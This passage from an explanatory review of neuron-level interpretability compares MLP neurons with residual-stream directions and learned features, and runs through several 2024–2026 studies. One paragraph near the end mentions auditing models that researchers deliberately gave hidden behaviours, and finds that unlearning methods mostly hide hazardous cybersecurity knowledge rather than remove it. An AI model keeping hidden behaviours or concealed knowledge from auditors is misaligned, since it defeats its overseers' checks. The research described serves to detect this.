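Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at how a neuron affects the model's output as well as what activates it. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by these inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

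To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. It identifies the words that a vector in the residual stream makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, assumes that all layers use the same coordinates and compares the vector directly with the directions that the model uses at its last step to choose a word.

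The J-lens first estimates what later layers do to the vector. Small changes to the stream at one layer produce approximately proportional changes in the final stream, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes this relationship. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. If J is the average for a layer, o is a neuron's output vector and vₖ is the final direction for word k, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

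score of word k = vₖ · (J o)

Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0) and the final direction for "John" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the logit lens shows no connection. If later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.3, 0.9), the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.9.

The "John" neuron also shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds its output vector with the sign flipped. Applying the J-lens to the vector without flipping the sign would give the words that the neuron makes less likely.

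Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, since unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron in different contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so many unrelated inputs can have one consistent effect. That makes the neuron easy to interpret as a step towards an answer, but someone using it to detect Bible passages would also pick up text about password crackers.

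The J-lens has limits that could make the 1% too low. It covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss any part of a neuron's contribution that no single token expresses. Its results are also noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest case of mixed neurons, compound words, in early layers. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and described an improved version, the J++ lens, that mostly discards them.

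Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If its meaning changed between layers, a list of readable neurons would be much less useful.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Another old objection to interpreting single neurons is that no single neuron holds a fact. Shone and Dunlap agree that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model that names the author of the fourth Gospel might use some neurons for the Bible, others for apostles and others for the name "John". The fact would then be spread across neurons that a person can interpret.

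The same pattern appeared in the Dallas question, which had separate neurons for "capital", "Texas" and "say Austin". It also fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that removing a single neuron for a person's occupation barely changed the model's answers. It differs from a direction such as the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model, where the neurons with large weights had little to do with Arabic individually.

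Some predictions depend on only a few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying their function in advance. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always active were enough to replace all the MLP neurons in six layers. The median KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.053. If the full model were certain of the next token, this would mean the reduced model gave that token a probability of about 95%.

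Many prompts remained unexplained. The search may have missed groups that exist, or the model may use too many neurons on those prompts for any small group to be enough.

### Sparsity in 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model, but inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

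In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Approximate rise per doubling of parameters |
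|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 60% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 50% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 20% |

These numbers don't measure whether a neuron has a single function. A larger model might use more neurons because it represents more information about each token, and every one of those neurons could be fully interpretable. The test also becomes stricter as models improve. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, an allowed rise of 2.9% is 0.087 for the small model but only 0.058 for the large one.

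Still, they are a serious problem for anyone hoping to explain a whole prediction neuron by neuron. Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons covered only one choice between two verb forms. With the other neurons set to zero, a dense model needed tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token to keep all its predictions nearly intact.

In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how typical the 7.8% that Goodfire kept is. Goodfire left the shared expert intact and did not count it in that figure. With the shared expert included, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of ranking expert neurons within each layer, reduced the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparser than the dense Gemma 3 models, but by less than the original figure suggests.

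Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to "def" in Python code and to "bank" in news articles, but the router sends its expert only code. Measurements on those tokens will show only the response to "def". In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within experts. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, in which the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

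In one sense, the router's sorting is a real part of the model. If an expert never receives news articles, how its neuron would respond to "bank" in them has no effect on the model's output. Checking that response matters more for the general claim that neurons are inherently readable, which should hold for dense models too.

### Neurons that recur across models

If a neuron's function reflects something about language rather than an accident of training, other models should have a similar neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that just 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models.

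Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how this changes with size. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models from different families, including Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and computed the correlation between every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match, and called them Rosetta Neurons. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N as

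R = c × N^α

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Image models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, which rules out the possibility that larger models simply offer more chances to find a match.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with superposition. As in the toy networks, the most important concepts each get a nearly dedicated neuron, and these concepts tend to be the same across models. The rest share neurons, in mixtures that differ from model to model. As a model grows, more concepts get their own neuron, but the number that share neurons grows faster.

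The theory predicts that as models grow, shared neurons become more selective while the rest stay mixed, and the measurements matched this prediction. Shared neurons also became more specialised, for example in code and mathematics. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used these neurons' activations to select code for further training, and the resulting model did as well as one trained on correctly labelled code.

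This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view that nearly all neurons are clean, because the shared neurons are a shrinking minority. But a neuron can have one clear function without having a counterpart in another model. If one model has a single neuron for Colorado and another has separate neurons for Denver and the Rocky Mountains, at most one of the second model's two neurons can count as shared. A neuron with a broad function might also look less selective than one with a narrow function. Researchers could test this by applying Goodfire's mode analysis to the neurons without counterparts. If most of them had several unrelated modes, that would support superposition, and if most had one, different models may divide up the same subjects differently.

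## When a neuron and a direction can stand in for each other

People who want to use a concept inside a model, rather than explain the whole model, usually want to turn it up, remove it or detect it. Every MLP neuron has a direction in the residual stream, its output vector. Whether the neuron and that direction are interchangeable depends on which of the three uses someone has in mind.

Neuron j adds aⱼoⱼ to the stream, where aⱼ is its activation and oⱼ is its output vector.

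### Turning a concept up

If someone raises the activation of neuron j by δ and leaves the other neurons alone, the stream changes by

(aⱼ + δ)oⱼ − aⱼoⱼ = δoⱼ

Increasing neuron j's activation by δ at a token has exactly the same effect as adding the steering vector δoⱼ to the stream at that token, right after the layer. If the stream is (2, 1), the neuron's output vector oⱼ is (1, 0) and δ is 2, the result is (4, 1) either way, so the rest of the model computes the same thing.

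Some models, including Gemma 2, rescale an MLP layer's whole output before adding it to the stream. Raising one neuron then also changes what the others contribute, so the match is only approximate. Holding a neuron at a fixed value also differs from adding a fixed vector. Holding the neuron at 5 adds 5oⱼ to the stream at a token where its activation would have been 0, but only oⱼ where it would have been 4.

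Each neuron has one output vector, but many different combinations of neurons can produce the same steering vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is because each layer has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions.

The *Neuron Persona Library* relies on this equivalence. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down by adding a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" With one neuron pushed up, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." It claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%).

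The pushes were very large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole stream vector. If the stream has length 100 and the output vector has length 1, a push of 1.25 is equivalent to raising the neuron's activation by 125, which is probably far more than it ever rises in ordinary text. So the library shows how the model reacts to these vectors, but that reaction may have little to do with what the neurons normally do. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful comparison, since they might also produce strange identities.

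### Removing a concept

Suppose the stream x after the layer is (2, 1), the output vector of neuron j is (1, 0), and its activation is 1.5. Silencing the neuron means setting its activation to zero, which subtracts what it added:

(2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 1)

Deleting the direction means subtracting everything the stream has along it. The dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 0) is 2, so the result is

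(2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The results differ because other parts of the model also wrote 0.5 along the same direction. If oⱼ has length 1, the two operations agree only when x · oⱼ = aⱼ, that is, when everything else in the stream adds up to zero along oⱼ. That would be a coincidence, because so many neurons and attention heads write to the same few thousand dimensions.

Deleting the direction can also damage other concepts. Suppose another concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5, so it contributes (3, 4) to the stream. Deleting (1, 0) turns this into (0, 4), and the reading along the concept's own direction falls from 5 to 3.2. Silencing the neuron doesn't change what other components wrote, although it can affect what later layers compute.

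This makes some of the earlier results hard to compare. Ablating the sentiment direction did more damage than removing the French neuron, but the sentiment experiment removed what every component had written along the direction, in every layer, while the French one removed the contribution of a single neuron. The difference in damage therefore doesn't show that directions matter more than neurons.

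### Detecting a concept

A neuron's activation is one coordinate of its layer's activation vector, so reading the neuron is the same as reading a direction in that layer's activation space. However, the activation is a nonlinear function of the residual stream.

A ReLU neuron differs little from a direction. Its activation is ReLU(r · x), where r is its input weights, so it exceeds a positive threshold, such as 2, exactly when the linear probe r · x does. As a yes-or-no detector with such a threshold, the neuron is therefore as accurate as the probe.

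The gated neurons in Llama and Qwen can do something that no linear probe can. Such a neuron computes SiLU(g) × u from two dot products with the stream, g and u. Take three stream vectors, the third halfway between the other two:

| Stream vector | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Halfway between A and B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11.9 |

A linear probe's value at the midpoint between A and B is the average of its values at A and B, so it can't be above a threshold at the midpoint and below it at both A and B. The gated neuron's activation can, because it is high only when g and u are both high.

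Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, report that in many gated neurons the two sets of input weights are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. They suggest that this allows "double checking", in which the neuron is strongly active only if both versions of the concept are present.

One study measured the cosines between neurons' input weights and output vectors in 12 models to see whether neurons write along the directions they read. In an "enrichment" neuron, the output vector points roughly the same way as what the neuron detects, so it strengthens a concept that is already there. In a "depletion" neuron, it points roughly the opposite way. For example, the neuron might detect that the model is about to write "review" and make that word less likely. Enrichment neurons dominate in the early-middle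 layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion.

Other neurons have output vectors at right angles to everything they read, so the output vector is an unreliable guide to what a neuron detects. For a depletion neuron, using the output vector as a probe could even give a negative reading when the neuron detects its concept.

The sign of a gated neuron's output vector is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both the output vector and the u weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because flipping the u weights also flips the sign of the activation. Anyone steering with the output vector therefore has to check which sign the neuron's activations normally have, as with the "John" neuron.

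### Treating learned features as neurons

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write an SAE and a basic MLP layer in nearly the same mathematical form. It is therefore natural to study SAE features as people used to study neurons, by collecting the texts that activate a feature most, having a language model describe them, and setting the feature to zero to see what changes.

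Neuronpedia, a website named after neurons, lets people search over 50 million learned features and other vectors and use them to steer models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning features up and down, much as Radford and colleagues had done with the sentiment unit.

Raising a feature by δ likewise adds δ times its direction to the activation vector, but setting the feature to zero doesn't remove the vector's whole component along that direction. In the earlier example, the sparsity penalty made an SAE's feature value for the vector (3, 4) 4.5 along (0.6, 0.8), instead of the true value of 5. Subtracting the feature's contribution therefore leaves (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the concept's original component.

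A neuron still differs from an SAE feature in that the model itself computes and uses the neuron's activation. Only the SAE computes a feature's activation, and the model runs the same without it. Silencing a neuron therefore removes a step of the model's computation, while silencing a feature changes the model's activations along a direction the SAE learned.

### Neurons as ready-made tools

Probes, SAEs and most steering vectors need training data, but neurons are already part of the model. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could serve the same purposes. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote according to the J-lens.

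These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

This difference makes sense. Steering with a neuron is the same operation as steering with a vector, so it only needs one of several hundred thousand output vectors to point in a useful direction. For detection, a trained classifier can adjust its weights to the exact task, while a neuron's input weights are already fixed. For example, a neuron that responds to weapons in general would be a mediocre detector of instructions for building them. Neurons are still attractive when there are no labelled examples to train on.

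Hewitt's warning that a steering vector may do something else at a different length applies to neurons' output vectors too.

Neurons are also convenient for comparing a model before and after further training. Neuron 500 of a layer is still neuron 500 afterwards, so researchers don't need to match up two lists of learned features. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, which helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

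*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) also argues for reading neurons directly, but its result, a list with one score per neuron, is close to a direction. To study Python's "for" loops in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model, the method takes each neuron's average activation at the word "for" when it starts a loop. It subtracts the neuron's average at the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment, and divides the difference by how much the neuron usually varies in ordinary code. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 and a usual variation of 0.5 scores 4.

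This gives one score per neuron. Together the scores form a vector, and Wilam compares such vectors by their cosine. Apart from the division, this is the same difference of averages that Tigges and colleagues used to find a sentiment direction, but computed on MLP neurons. It becomes a study of neurons in the next step, which selects the 5% of neurons with the largest scores. Someone looking for a direction would keep all the scores and use them as weights.

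The division depends on the axes because each neuron has its own usual variation, so rotating the layer first would give a different result. This dependence is reasonable in an MLP layer, where the axes are special, but would be harder to justify in the residual stream.

### Splitting a neuron into several directions

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, treat each neuron as a bundle of directions. They first score every token in the vocabulary against one of the neuron's weight vectors. Scores against the output vector, for example, show which tokens the neuron promotes. If only a few tokens stand out, the scores have high kurtosis, the same measure used to find the outliers in the residual stream. Among neurons already known to promote a single concept, the typical one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same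 layers in one model and 95% in another.

For a weight vector w, their method, ROTATE, searches for a vector v that minimises

1 − cos(w, v) − λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

The first part keeps v close to the original vector, and the last part favours a v for which a few tokens stand out. After finding one such vector, the method ignores its main tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results "vocabulary channels". The search uses only the model's weights, so it needs no text.

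They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each channel, a language model wrote some texts that matched the channel's description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the layer, 46–71% of channels passed, compared with 33–49% of the SAE features closest to the same neurons and 17–25% in a random baseline.

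They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights:

w_new = w − (w · v)v

This is another kind of removal, which deletes a direction from one neuron's weights but does not remove what the rest of the model writes along that direction. If the neuron's weight vector w is (1, 0) and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), the new weight vector is (0.64, −0.48).

Removing a channel from a neuron's gate weights reduced the neuron's activation to almost zero on texts that matched the channel and hardly changed it on other texts. This is partly expected, because each text was assigned to the channel it aligned with most. Removing a channel from a neuron's output vector made that channel's tokens appear 87–90% less often when the model was used to put the vector into words. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens slightly more common.

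In direct comparisons, descriptions of a neuron based on the channels are usually better than descriptions based on the texts that activate it most, especially for somewhat weaker activations. But the channels don't prove that the neuron is a mixture of separate concepts, since any vector is a sum of other vectors. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).

Avrahamy and colleagues note that a neuron contributes all its output channels whenever it is active. If those channels were mostly unrelated, this would conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Both could be right if most of a neuron's output channels are variations on one subject. Counting how many channels concern unrelated subjects would help settle whether they are.

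### When mixing the terms does harm

Researchers often use "neuron" and "vector" for the same thing. For example, Avrahamy and colleagues took their known single-concept neurons from a paper that calls them "concept vectors". This is harmless if it is clear what they changed or measured.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests an earlier paper's claim that direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes models less toxic mainly by dampening a few "toxic neurons". DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. The 2024 paper counts a neuron as toxic if any of the ten tokens closest to its output vector are toxic, and uses "toxic neurons" and "toxic value vectors" for the same units. Setting these neurons to their activations after DPO produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's drop in toxicity, depending on the model.

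The switch doesn't harm the experiment, because each neuron has exactly one output vector and the paper states clearly that it changed activations. But the result doesn't show that the toxic direction hardly matters, though a reader could easily take it that way. Suppose the toxic neurons add 2 along that direction and thousands of other neurons together add 8. Silencing the toxic neurons removes only a fifth of the total, while deleting the direction removes all of it.

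Calling the axes of the residual stream "neurons" has done more harm. Arora and colleagues found that it made neurons look much worse than SAE features as units for small circuits. Barez and colleagues also write of "neuron axes" in the residual stream, but this is harmless because they are explaining that nothing in the stream's computation singles out these axes. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire avoid the problem by defining a neuron at the start as a hidden unit of an MLP layer, measured after the nonlinearity.

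The word "feature" causes a similar problem. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects how the model uses it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define it as any subspace, whether or not it means anything. Saying that a layer has more features than neurons is a bold claim under the first definition, but it is trivially true under the second for any layer with at least two neurons, because a plane contains infinitely many directions.

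Joshi and colleagues are more worried that researchers will treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another, for example by using a probe's accuracy to justify a claim about control. Using the word "feature" in both kinds of claim hides the difference. The word "neuron" causes the same problem, because what a neuron reads, what it writes and what happens when it is removed are separate facts. A depletion neuron, for example, writes nearly the opposite of what it reads.

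### The nine cases side by side

In some cases, neurons were compared with alternatives such as random directions, directions fitted to labels or SAE features. In others, there was no direct comparison. In the table, axes count as special if the network's computation or training sets them apart from other directions.

| Case | Layer | Are its axes special? | Did one neuron do as well as a direction? | What the test measured |
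|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Last convolutional layer | Yes, because of ReLU | Better than random directions, usually worse than learned combinations | Overlap with labelled parts of images |
| Word vectors and the residual stream | Word2vec vectors; transformer residual streams | Not in word2vec's objective; slightly in the stream, probably because of Adam | No. In the stream, axes were slightly better than random directions and clearly worse than learned ones | Correlation with other models, brain activity and linguistic properties |
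| Sentiment | Memory of an LSTM | Yes, because of its gates | Nearly (92.30% against 92.88%) | Accuracy on film reviews |
| InceptionV1 | Later convolutional layers | Yes, because of ReLU | Disputed, with no direct comparison | Which images activate a neuron and what later neurons use |
| Toy networks | Small hidden layer | Only with a ReLU on that layer | Yes for common concepts, no for rare ones | Weights between known concepts and neurons |
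| One-layer transformer | MLP with 512 neurons | Yes, because of ReLU | No (median score of 0 against 12 for SAE features) | How well a person could explain examples |
| Days of the week | Residual stream | At most slightly | Not tested; putting the days in order takes two dimensions | Whether moving a day around a circle changes the answer |
| Dallas, Texas, Austin | MLP neurons in Llama; transcoder features in Claude | Yes for the neurons | Small groups of neurons gave similar results to groups of features, but in different models | Whether changing a group changes the answer as expected |
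| Qwen and Llama | Gated MLP neurons | Yes, because of the gates | About level for steering, usually worse than trained classifiers for detection | How well descriptions predict activations; steering; detection of harmful text |
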